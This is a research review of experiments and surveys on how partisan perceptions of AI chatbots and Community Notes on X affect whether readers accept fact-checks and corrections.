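Readers who think an AI favours the other party still move toward the truth when it corrects them, but by less. In the most direct test, a warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own party reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. A slant that nobody pointed out made much less difference, and readers from different parties can react differently to the name of a famous AI. Partisans also tend to pick the AI that seems closest to their own politics. That may matter at least as much as resistance to corrections, because people believe an AI's wrong answers too.

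### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

Martel and Rand measured how much people distrusted fact-checkers, but DiGiuseppe and Robison induced distrust in randomly chosen participants. In December 2025 and January 2026 they asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Of the first 2,414 people, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the claims.

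In the final sample, 2,144 people each discussed one of their own false beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The model had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read a general caution that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the last word.
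- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. For Republicans, the text blamed mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. For Democrats, it blamed cable news, X and conservative websites.
- The last group read the same warning plus some facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him pictured with Trump at the White House.

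All the facts about Altman were true, so an honest critic could make the same company look like an ally of either party.

People rated their agreement with the false claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, by 0.93 among people who read the warning about training data, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The warning that included Altman reduced the effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the one about training data alone reduced it by 23% (9% to 35%). The difference between the two warnings is well within the margin of error, so the details about Altman may have added nothing.

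The stronger warning did more to stop people from changing their minds completely. In the control group, 34.4% gave up the false claim entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning.

The general caution made almost no difference. After allowing for people's starting beliefs, DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that it reduced the AI's influence by 0.03 points, compared with 0.34 for the stronger warning. People seem able to accept that an AI makes mistakes and still listen to it, but they listened less when they heard that its mistakes went against their side.

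The 28% may be too low, because no group rated the same claim twice without an AI arguing against it. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had agreed with a false claim, and some of them would have rated it lower the second time anyway. If 0.3 points of the fall would have happened without any argument, then the AI persuaded the control group by 0.90 points and the group with the stronger warning by 0.56. The warning would then have removed 38% of the effect, although the loss in points would be the same.

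The warnings weakened persuasion among Democrats as well as Republicans, even though Republicans have heard more complaints about "woke AI". The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but that difference could easily be chance. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

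Strong partisans, people who especially dislike the other party and people with little trust in AI didn't react differently from anyone else. It also didn't matter whether the person's own party tends to favour the false claim. A Republican who believed in rent control, a policy more popular on the left, also listened less to an AI that seemed to be on the left. This is easier to explain as people discounting the source than as people defending their party's doctrine. But with about 540 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between types of people.

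### Arguing back

Nyhan and Reifler thought that a reader who distrusts a source can ignore it. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for this in the transcripts. They counted how much each person wrote, and had a second AI model compare transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative or more dismissive of the two. They converted the results of about 30 comparisons per transcript into a score, similar to a chess rating.

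People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. There was little evidence that they became more dismissive or lost interest. The warning seems to have turned the conversation into a debate in which they looked for reasons to reject what the AI told them.

Readers can't get replies to their objections from a context note, so distrust might reduce its effect by more than the 28% found for a dialogue. But someone who spends five seconds on a note may not think of any objections. Nobody has run this experiment with notes.

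People who saw the stronger warning also rated the conversation as less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations), were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (0.20), and trusted chatbots less (0.10). These effects are small, but the drop in willingness could add up, because someone who avoids the next conversation loses all of its benefit instead of 28%.

These results come from one short conversation with one model, and researchers gave the warning in neutral language to paid participants. Politicians repeat their attacks for years, which should do more harm, but not everyone in their audiences trusts them. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about the politics of AI. If attacks on "woke AI" from the right and campaigns such as "QuitGPT" from the left change that, the average effects measured so far may be too optimistic.

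### Slanted chatbots without a warning

He and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-5.1, gave each a real political slant, and didn't warn anyone about it. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to convey left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Each had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and to cite a fact-checker such as Snopes or Reuters if it could.

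The researchers listed some of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. Coloured badges in the answers marked each source as left or right. The researchers didn't describe the bots as liberal or conservative, but most people worked out which side each one was on.

In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then asked one bot about four headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again after the answer. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

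| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction by nearly a point, and a wrong verdict on a true headline moved it about as far in the wrong direction. An "unverifiable" verdict usually made people more doubtful, unlike ChatGPT's hedged answers in 2023. Some of these changes may have come from people simply going along with a verdict they had read seconds earlier.

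### When a bot's slant does matter

The bots' politics had no detectable effect on how much trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines, the effect depended on whom the headline favoured. He and colleagues placed each participant, bot and headline on a seven-point scale from left to right, using the participant's own impression of the bot. If a strong conservative (7) thinks a bot is slightly liberal (3), the distance between them is 4. In the first experiment, each extra point of distance from the bot changed the gain in trust by

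0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between the participant and the headline)

The effect of the bot's distance is zero when the headline is about 1.9 points away (0.099 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 1.9). When the headline is farther away than that, a more distant bot does worse.

| Distance from the headline | Effect of each point of distance from the bot | Effect of a bot 4 points away instead of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.099 | +0.40 |
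| 2 | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.105 | −0.42 |

Suppose the strong conservative sees a true headline that flatters Democrats, and both the headline and the bot that confirms it seem 4 points away. The formula then takes 0.42 off an average gain of 0.93, so the bot loses almost half of its influence, more than ChatGPT lost in the warning experiment. This happens only when the news is unwelcome and the bot seems to be far to the other side.

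The first row implies that a distant bot does better when it confirms welcome news. That is plausible, since agreement is more convincing from an opponent than from a friend, but it may also be an accident of fitting a straight line. When He and colleagues compared the ratings directly, they found no significant difference between bots on headlines close to the participant's politics. On distant headlines, the only significant difference was between the bots that seemed furthest away and those at a middling distance, so the bots that seemed closest didn't do detectably better than the most distant ones.

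Participants also described the bots' politics after using them, so someone who disliked an answer might then have judged the bot to be politically far from them. That would exaggerate the effect of distance. Comparing the bots by the politics the researchers gave them avoids this problem, because participants met both bots in random order. In that comparison, a bot from the participant's own side raised trust in true headlines more than the other bot did, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible.

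X shows only context notes that describe a post as misleading, so a note can't confirm a true post that readers would rather not believe. Notes therefore mostly make the kind of correction where a bot's slant made no detectable difference. Chatbots also have to tell people when a post is true.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under any post and get a public reply. Indicator reported that the most common message in the first six months was "@grok is this true". In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the first twelve weeks. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of them and asked for other information in 36.6%. More than three-quarters of the users had tagged Grok only once, and its replies usually reached few people besides the person who asked.

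*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 asking whether a post was true. Grok typically replied within a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts ever had a note shown, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true, so people who ask are about as likely to be doubting a true post as a false one. The slanted bots' politics sometimes mattered in this situation.

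Grok's replies have weaknesses that notes don't. No raters check them first, and only 30.4% of those in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link, so a reader who doubts Grok often has nothing to follow up. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok struggled when X users asked it to check claims during the war in June 2025. Some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted, and an AI model that classified the requests judged 24.4% of them to be rhetorical or to contain no question.

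### Different parties, different AIs

Perplexity, a rival AI company, also has an account on X that checks posts on request. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language fact-check request made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in their February 2026 version and 1,555,275 in the latest version, from September, according to Wack and Warren.

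According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. This fits the two brands, since Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, while Perplexity has no such reputation.

But both Grok and the other chatbot were more likely to rate posts by Republicans inaccurate than posts by Democrats, and users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. A chatbot's answers can also differ from its reputation. Americans who read leading models' answers to contentious political questions in 2025 judged Grok's the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*.

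Neither chatbot's verdicts were much use as a final ruling. In the September version, which covered 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings, close to the 59.3% rate at which the three fact-checkers agreed with one another. Agreement was low partly because ordinary posts, many of which mix fact with opinion, are hard to rate. In earlier figures from 100 posts, the chatbots were further behind, at 54.5% for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

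Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses split by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

Republicans and Democrats also differed sharply in how much they trusted Grok, so the name probably made its fact-checks more convincing to Republicans and less convincing to Democrats. Perplexity may have avoided this divide because most people have no opinion about its politics. If so, readers see an unfamiliar company's AI as neutral only until someone gives them a reason not to, as the warning about ChatGPT did.

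This matters for the notes that X drafts with Grok but shows under the name Community Notes. Naming Grok on these notes would tell people more about who wrote them, but on this evidence it would probably also divide readers. A Democrat who accepted the facts about Pratt's votes might wonder why Musk's AI was presenting them.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave people different reasons to think an AI was partisan:

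| Study | How people learned about the AI's politics | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | An explicit warning of bias against their party | 28% less belief change |
| Renault and colleagues | The name of a well-known AI | Responses split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity |
| He and colleagues | The outlets it cited and the way it wrote | Little difference, except on some unwelcome true headlines |

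Noticing a slant seems to do less harm than hearing that the slant makes the answers unreliable. Most participants in He and colleagues' study noticed which side the bots were on, yet they generally accepted the verdicts. Similarly, someone can think that The Guardian leans left and still believe it when it reports that a quotation is fake. The warning about ChatGPT kept people from separating bias from reliability in this way, because it told them that the bias could affect the answers they were about to read.

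A brand name probably works like a warning that readers have already heard. Its effect depends on what each reader knows about the company, so it can differ between parties even when the fact-check's wording is the same.

The tasks also differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants defended a view they already held against an AI trying to change it. Participants in the study by He and colleagues asked a bot about a headline, and many probably didn't care much whether it was true. The slanted bots also cited professional fact-checkers where possible, which may have reassured people on both sides. An experiment that warned half its readers about the slanted bots, and kept the bots the same for everyone, would show whether the warning or the task made the difference.

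Context notes are more like the headline task. Few readers will have a settled view on whether one update of the Los Angeles count contained votes for Pratt. So on most posts, a note's perceived slant may do little to weaken its effect, as long as nobody has persuaded readers that the note's author works for the other side.

### Choosing a friendly annotator

Given the choice, people mostly picked the bot that matched their politics. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right one. Moderates chose the left bot by 75.4% to 24.6%. More than a third of conservatives also chose it, perhaps because they recognised more of the outlets on its list.

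The left bot labelled between 88% and 91% of true headlines correctly, compared with between 80% and 86% for the right bot. If one bot labelled 90% of true headlines correctly and another 83%, and both called the rest false, then based on the changes in trust from the second experiment, the first would raise trust in true headlines by 0.88 points on average and the second by 0.73. The real gap was probably smaller, because the bots labelled some of the missed headlines "Unverifiable" instead of false.

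AIs can also contradict each other. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. The disagreement seems to have persisted. Wack and Warren gave a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026 to one of Perplexity's models. Among the claims that model could settle, it contradicted 16% of the "true" verdicts and 20% of the "false" ones.

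A rough calculation combining the studies compares the gap in trust created by contradictory AI verdicts with the gap created by a warning of bias. Two readers start with the same trust in a true post, and one asks Grok while the other asks Perplexity. If one AI confirms the post and the other calls it false, the changes in the first experiment would leave the readers about 1.9 points apart on the five-point scale (0.93 + 0.96). This happens with about one post in seven, so the average gap is 0.26 points. If instead both readers get the same correct verdict, but one has heard that the AI is biased against their party and changes their trust 28% less, the gap is again 0.26 points (0.28 × 0.93). For false posts, the same calculation gives 0.17 from contradictory verdicts and 0.22 from the warning.

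Readers who pick different AIs could end up about as far apart as readers who use the same AI after one side's trust in it has been attacked. Choosing an AI does more harm than a slant that nobody mentions, which hardly changed people's responses. The harm also differs from that of distrust, because a trusting reader who gets a wrong answer moves away from the truth, while a suspicious reader who gets a correct one still moves toward it.

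However, the calculation doesn't show that the parties would drift apart. Many of the contradictions between Grok and Perplexity may be ordinary mistakes that favour neither side. If so, Republicans and Democrats who use different AIs would disagree about more individual posts, but neither party would move steadily in its preferred direction. The parties would drift apart if each AI's mistakes tended to favour the views of the people who choose it, and a company that wanted to keep those users would have a motive to let that happen.

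Choosing a friendly AI can also do some good. A Pratt supporter who would never ask Perplexity, and who dismisses fact-checkers as Democrats, might still ask Grok whether an update had left out Pratt's votes. A correct answer would then come from a source the supporter trusts. The harm from choosing a friendly AI therefore depends much more on how far the AIs' answers differ than on which party prefers which brand.

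Community Notes limits this problem because everyone who sees a post gets the same note. But people may be turning from notes to chatbots. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have fared if X had not introduced Grok. In the three months after the launch, there were fewer requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings than projected. A projection can't rule out other causes, and Renault and colleagues, who also saw fewer proposed notes after the launch, say their data don't show that Grok was responsible.

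## Does correcting people make them distrust the annotator?

Correcting people probably makes them trust the annotator somewhat less. In two experiments, readers were more suspicious of journalists who debunked a claim than of journalists who confirmed one, whatever the readers' politics. There is less evidence that partisans then decide the annotator works for the other side. But an annotator that applies one standard to everybody will usually flag one party more than the other, which gives people who count the flags a reason to suspect it of bias.

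### Readers trust corrections less than confirmations

Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn asked 691 people how likely eight political and economic claims were to be true, including the false claim that congressional salaries had risen 231% in 30 years. Each person then read a real fact-check that either confirmed or corrected one of the claims. About 22% of people who read a correction strongly distrusted the journalist, compared with about 10% of those who read a confirmation, according to the researchers' account in Nieman Lab, *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024).

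The second experiment used marketing claims, such as whether a cooking hack saved time, and didn't call the articles fact-checks. Readers were again more distrustful of journalists who corrected claims, so hostility to political fact-checking doesn't fully explain the first result.

*People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) reports that both liberals and conservatives trusted journalists less when they debunked a claim, although conservatives were more distrustful overall. People who had already suspected that the claim was false also trusted the journalist less, and they can't have been annoyed at being proved wrong. Even people who changed their minds about the claim became more distrustful. A Pratt supporter could therefore accept the vote count and still trust the annotator less.

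Stein and Meyersohn think people expect one another to avoid being negative, and so question the motives of someone who contradicts another person. Their participants found corrections more surprising, wanted more evidence for them, and were more likely to think the journalist making the correction was exploiting the story.

The experiments compared corrections with confirmations, so confirmations may have raised trust as much as corrections lowered it. The political fact-checks were real, so journalists confirmed different claims from the ones they corrected, which may explain some of the gap in trust. Participants also found all the claims plausible, and Stein expects people to mind less when a journalist debunks something they already strongly disbelieve.

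If confirmations do earn trust, note writers on X are at a disadvantage. Only notes that label a post misleading appear, so readers never see the annotator agree with anyone. Grok confirms about half of the posts on which it gives a clear verdict. Readers could come to trust Grok more than Community Notes even if it were no more accurate.

Annotators may also lose trust by correcting themselves. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment with a false tweet from the Canadian broadcaster CBC claiming that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner. People who saw a correction had more accurate beliefs, and they understood the facts better when the CBC corrected itself than when a third party did. But they trusted the outlet's reporting less after either kind of correction. An AI writer that publicly withdrew a mistaken note would probably lose trust too.

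### Do people blame an AI for correcting their side?

Distrust is partisan only if people whose side loses think worse of the annotator than people whose side wins. Amaddio and colleagues tested this with a supposed automated fact-checker. In their first study, 302 people read that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. The fact-checker then told them that gun ownership hadn't changed.

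After the correction, supporters of gun control still believed the claim more than opponents did, but they were no more likely to call the system biased or unreliable. People's prior trust in AI predicted those ratings.

The second study, with 1,072 people, had a different result. This time participants learned that the system was either 67% or 97% accurate, and supporters of gun control rated it as less reliable than opponents did. The study combined views on guns with general ideology on a seven-point scale, and each step toward support for gun control lowered the reliability rating by 0.13 points out of seven. A firm supporter at 6 would rate the system about half a point below a firm opponent at 2. The effect on perceived bias was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

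The gap in reliability ratings was more than twice as large for the system with 67% accuracy as for the one with 97%. People who disliked the verdict seem to have used the error rate as an excuse to distrust the system, so publishing a mediocre accuracy figure for an AI writer might encourage partisans to dismiss that writer.

The system's verdict also seems to have mattered more than its reputation. In the first study, before seeing any corrections, conservatives expected the system to be less accurate than liberals did. In the second, after it debunked a claim that suited liberals, conservatives rated it more reliable than liberals did.

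In both studies, the claim suited the left, participants saw only one correction, and they were told that a non-partisan group funded the system. People are more likely to come to think an annotator picks on one side over months of notes. A better test would show people notes for several weeks, randomly vary how many of the notes corrected their own side, and measure their trust in the annotator throughout.

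### How a fair annotator can look partisan

Suppose parties A and B each post 1,000 items, and 10% of A's and 20% of B's are false. An annotator flags 90% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones, at the same rates for both parties.

| | Side A | Side B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False posts | 100 | 200 |
| True posts | 900 | 800 |
| False posts flagged | 90 | 180 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 45 | 40 |
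| Total flags | 135 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 18% |

Side B gets 63% more flags than side A, although the annotator applies the same standard to both. A third of side A's flags are mistakes, a larger share than side B's, because side A has more true posts that the annotator can wrongly flag and fewer false ones. Each side can therefore quote an accurate statistic that makes the annotator look unfair.

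A biased annotator could produce the same totals. If 10% of posts on each side were false, but the annotator wrongly flagged 130 of side B's 900 true posts, side B would again get 220 flags. To tell the two annotators apart, somebody has to check a sample of posts from each side and measure how often the annotator flags true ones.

The annotator might look even-handed if it flagged only 135 of side B's posts. But if 40 of those flags were still mistakes, it would catch only 95 of side B's 200 false posts.

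Most readers see only the notes in their own feeds, not the totals. Suppose each feed contains 900 posts from the reader's own side and 100 from the other. A reader on side B would see 198 flags on side B's posts and about 14 on side A's. A reader on side A would see about 122 flags on side A's posts and 22 on side B's. Both would see the annotator mostly correcting their own side.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend those who seemed conservative or pro-Trump. Mosleh and colleagues argue that even a neutral policy could produce this difference if one side shares more misinformation.

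### Why do Republicans' posts get more notes?

X's notes are just as lopsided, although raters from both sides have to approve them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mostly from the accounts the person followed. Republicans' posts received 70% of the approved notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats' posts. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with approved notes.

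In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats still wrote more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown considerably since Musk bought the company.

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many approved notes as Democrats' posts. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and raters approved those notes 1.5 times as often (10.4%, compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts).

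The approval rates are Renault and colleagues' best evidence that the difference in accuracy is real. Raters approved a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts, even after the researchers controlled for the post's topic and the author's follower count. If Democratic volunteers were just targeting Republicans, they would probably write many weak notes, and raters would approve a smaller share. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found almost the same ratio in a different sample. Among American posts with a proposed note, 12.9% of those from right-leaning accounts had an approved note, compared with 8.3% of those from left-leaning accounts. But they could count only posts that were still online, and they warn that the gap might partly reflect left-leaning users deleting their posts more often after a note.

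Volunteers may instead be looking harder at Republicans. The scoring rule can reject bad notes, but it can't supply missing ones. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, contributors tend to judge their political opponents' posts more harshly. *Request a Note* (2025) found that volunteers chose Republicans' posts more often than users requesting notes did, while the requests pointed more to Democrats' posts. But volunteers also favoured more misleading posts, so their choices could reflect accuracy as well as politics.

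Volunteers' choice of which posts to annotate probably can't explain the whole gap between the parties. If they had proposed equal numbers of notes on each party's posts, and raters had approved them at the same rates as now, Republicans would still have had about 1.5 times as many approved notes as Democrats.

However, the higher approval rate might not come entirely from accuracy. A note on a Republican's post needs support from raters on the right, and one on a Democrat's post needs support from raters on the left. If raters on the right accepted half of the accurate notes about their own side, and raters on the left only a third, the approval rates would differ by a factor of 1.5 even if both parties' posts were equally accurate. In the survey by Drolsbach and colleagues, replacing a label with a note increased doubt about their own side's misleading posts more among Trump supporters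 than among Biden supporters, which hints at such a difference. Raters may behave differently from the ordinary readers in that survey, but Renault and colleagues' claim that raters' bias can't explain the pattern is still a little too strong.

The raters' politics don't seem to be the cause. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, scored raters from −1 (always sides with Democrats) to +1 (always sides with Republicans), and the average was −0.08. The most active tenth, who cast a disproportionate share of ratings, leaned Republican. The score also counts approving a correction of a Republican's post as a vote against Republicans. If Republicans' posts are misleading more often than Democrats' posts, even a neutral rater would look slightly Democratic.

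A few people can influence which notes appear. When Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had been shown lost their approval.

Evidence from outside Community Notes also suggests a real difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy websites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. The trend was similar with two independent lists of untrustworthy sites, which makes it less likely that bias in one list explains the result. The simplest explanation is that Republicans' posts on X are misleading more often, and that volunteers' choices exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount.

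AI writers could widen the gap without any political aim. X's own AI writer chooses posts partly by predicting which will end up with a shown note. Notes on Republicans' posts did better in the past, so a model that learned from that record would probably choose more of those posts.

### The AI's own politics and its sources

An AI annotator also has a reputation from its other work. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, such as those on the death penalty and school vouchers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. People saw OpenAI's models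 as the most slanted, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's.

The researchers repeated the study on models released by late summer 2025. Free Systems reports that Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in every major model, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five. So Republicans' suspicion of AI isn't purely partisan.

Most of these questions were about values and had no correct answer, so the ratings don't show whether an accurate note about a vote count would also look slanted. But the impression of slant might carry over to factual notes. Someone who has read ChatGPT's case against the death penalty may be wary of a correction from the same company. Hall thinks people may see bias even in an AI that claims to give only the facts.

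An accurate note can also look partisan because of the sources it cites. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from 2024 a list of ten news outlets, four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning, and asked each model to use them to support or refute 12 political statements. Most citations of the listed outlets were to the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and very few were to Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner.

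The models couldn't search the web, and they invented most of the headlines they cited. Of ChatGPT's 4,096 citations, 3,990 didn't resemble any real headline the researchers found. Models that search should invent far fewer, but the GPT models with search that DeVerna and colleagues tested also tended to cite left-leaning sites.

The choice of source matters because Democrats and Republicans trust different outlets. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Net trust in CNN was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the gap for Fox News was just as large in the other direction. The gap for the New York Times was 73 points. A conservative who sees a link to CNN under the Pratt post may stop reading there, even if the county's own data show the same thing.

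Human writers have the same problem, and theirs is probably worse. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the slant of the outlets that volunteers cited was strongly correlated with the volunteers' own leanings (0.74). Raters seem to notice slanted sources. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning biased source made a note seem 3.8% less helpful, and citing a right-leaning one made it seem 1.5% less helpful. These effects are small, and they make it less likely that left-leaning sources explain why raters more often approve notes on Republicans' posts.

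Telling an AI to choose neutral sources may not work, because models are bad at recognizing neutrality. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content.

### What each party says it trusts

Few Americans say they put much trust in AI as a source of facts. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults that summer, only 7% put much trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest share for any of 15 sources. Nine percent said they would be very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it, compared with 49% for scientists and 17% for the media.

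What people say about AI may not predict how they react to its notes. In Horne's experiment, a warning from an AI lowered trust in false posts at least as much as one from fact-checkers did. People in the AP-NORC survey may have been thinking of chatbots' mistakes, whereas a note gives a specific claim and a link they can check.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, an older survey, found a party gap in views of professional fact-checkers. Newer surveys show similar gaps for journalists. The first row below comes from a December 2025 survey covered in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are much more confident than Republicans*, and the other rows come from AP-NORC.

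| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident that journalists act in the public's interest | 61% | 25% |
| Think media reporting is rarely or never factual | 18% | 45% |
| Trust federal agencies' information at least moderately, 2024 | 72% | 26% |
| The same, 2026 | 41% | 49% |

The gap may be smaller for Community Notes, at about 10 points out of 100 in the survey by Drolsbach and colleagues. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that people across the political spectrum trust the programme, though they based this partly on what users posted about it. They warn that confidence might fall if notes appeared more often on contested subjects, so people may trust the programme partly because it doesn't show some notes.

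Trust in a crowd also depends on who is in it and how it reaches its judgment. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Martel and colleagues in which members of both parties preferred experts to ordinary people as judges of content. But participants trusted a panel of ordinary people at least as much as experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each party, and had discussed the case. X's raters are numerous and politically mixed, but they vote without discussing the notes with each other.

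Between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one, trust in information from federal agencies fell by about 30 points among Democrats and rose by more than 20 among Republicans. A note that cites an agency such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might therefore have persuaded more Democrats in 2024 and more Republicans in 2026, even if its wording stayed the same.

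## How should an assistant be set up to give context that both sides accept?

Both parties are most likely to accept an assistant that explains instead of giving only a verdict, avoids accusations, and shows its notes to everyone only after a politically mixed group has checked them. Each of these choices has a drawback, usually less speed or coverage. An assistant also can't be neutral in every sense, because the common definitions of neutrality conflict.

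### What the note should say

In the survey by Drolsbach and colleagues, people trusted real notes more than bare labels, so the assistant should explain what is wrong with a post. The most useful explanation supplies whatever the post leaves out. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a note writer that lists the gaps in a post, such as the name of a bill it attacks, before searching the web. It beat the same model searching without the list in 59% of comparisons. In 69% of comparisons, human evaluators also preferred its notes to human-written notes that X's raters had found helpful, mainly because its notes covered more of the context.

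Each extra sentence of explanation can be wrong, and gives a hostile reader something else to dispute. A note on the Pratt post needs the vote counts and a link to them, but not a history of election rumours.

Wording matters too. In two experiments, Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the ten MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives trusted least out of a set of 20. In one, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones, so Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. In the other, it could rephrase whole sentences in a style closer to that of conservatives, so an executive order originally called "a license to discriminate" became one "viewed as permitting discrimination".

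The word-swap experiment had 176 Republican participants, and the rephrasing experiment had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. For each headline, participants saw either the original or the new version at random. Feroz and Kunst also simulated the participants with o3-mini, giving it each person's age, race, gender and attitudes and asking it to answer as that person would. The table shows how rewording changed the ratings of real and simulated conservatives, in points on seven-point scales.

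| | Word swaps, real | Word swaps, simulated | Rephrasing, real | Rephrasing, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline is trustworthy | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Headline tells the whole story | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |

Swapping words made no detectable difference to real conservatives' trust, but rephrasing raised it modestly. Rephrasing also raised liberals' trust by 0.16 points, so it didn't alienate MSNBC's own side. It worked best on people with little trust in the media, who are the hardest for a note to reach.

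The model greatly overestimated how well its own edits would work. It predicted a clear response to word swaps that real conservatives hardly noticed, and it predicted that rephrasing would reduce the impression of bias almost three times as much as it did. Five other OpenAI models also wrongly predicted that word swaps would work, and three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the rephrased headlines. A company that tested its notes only on simulated partisans could easily choose wording that has no effect on real ones.

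Comparing versions side by side can mislead in the same way. When another group of conservatives saw the original and word-swapped headlines together, they rated the word-swapped ones slightly less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100). Readers of a real note see only one version, so preference tests like the one by Singh and colleagues may exaggerate how much readers would notice.

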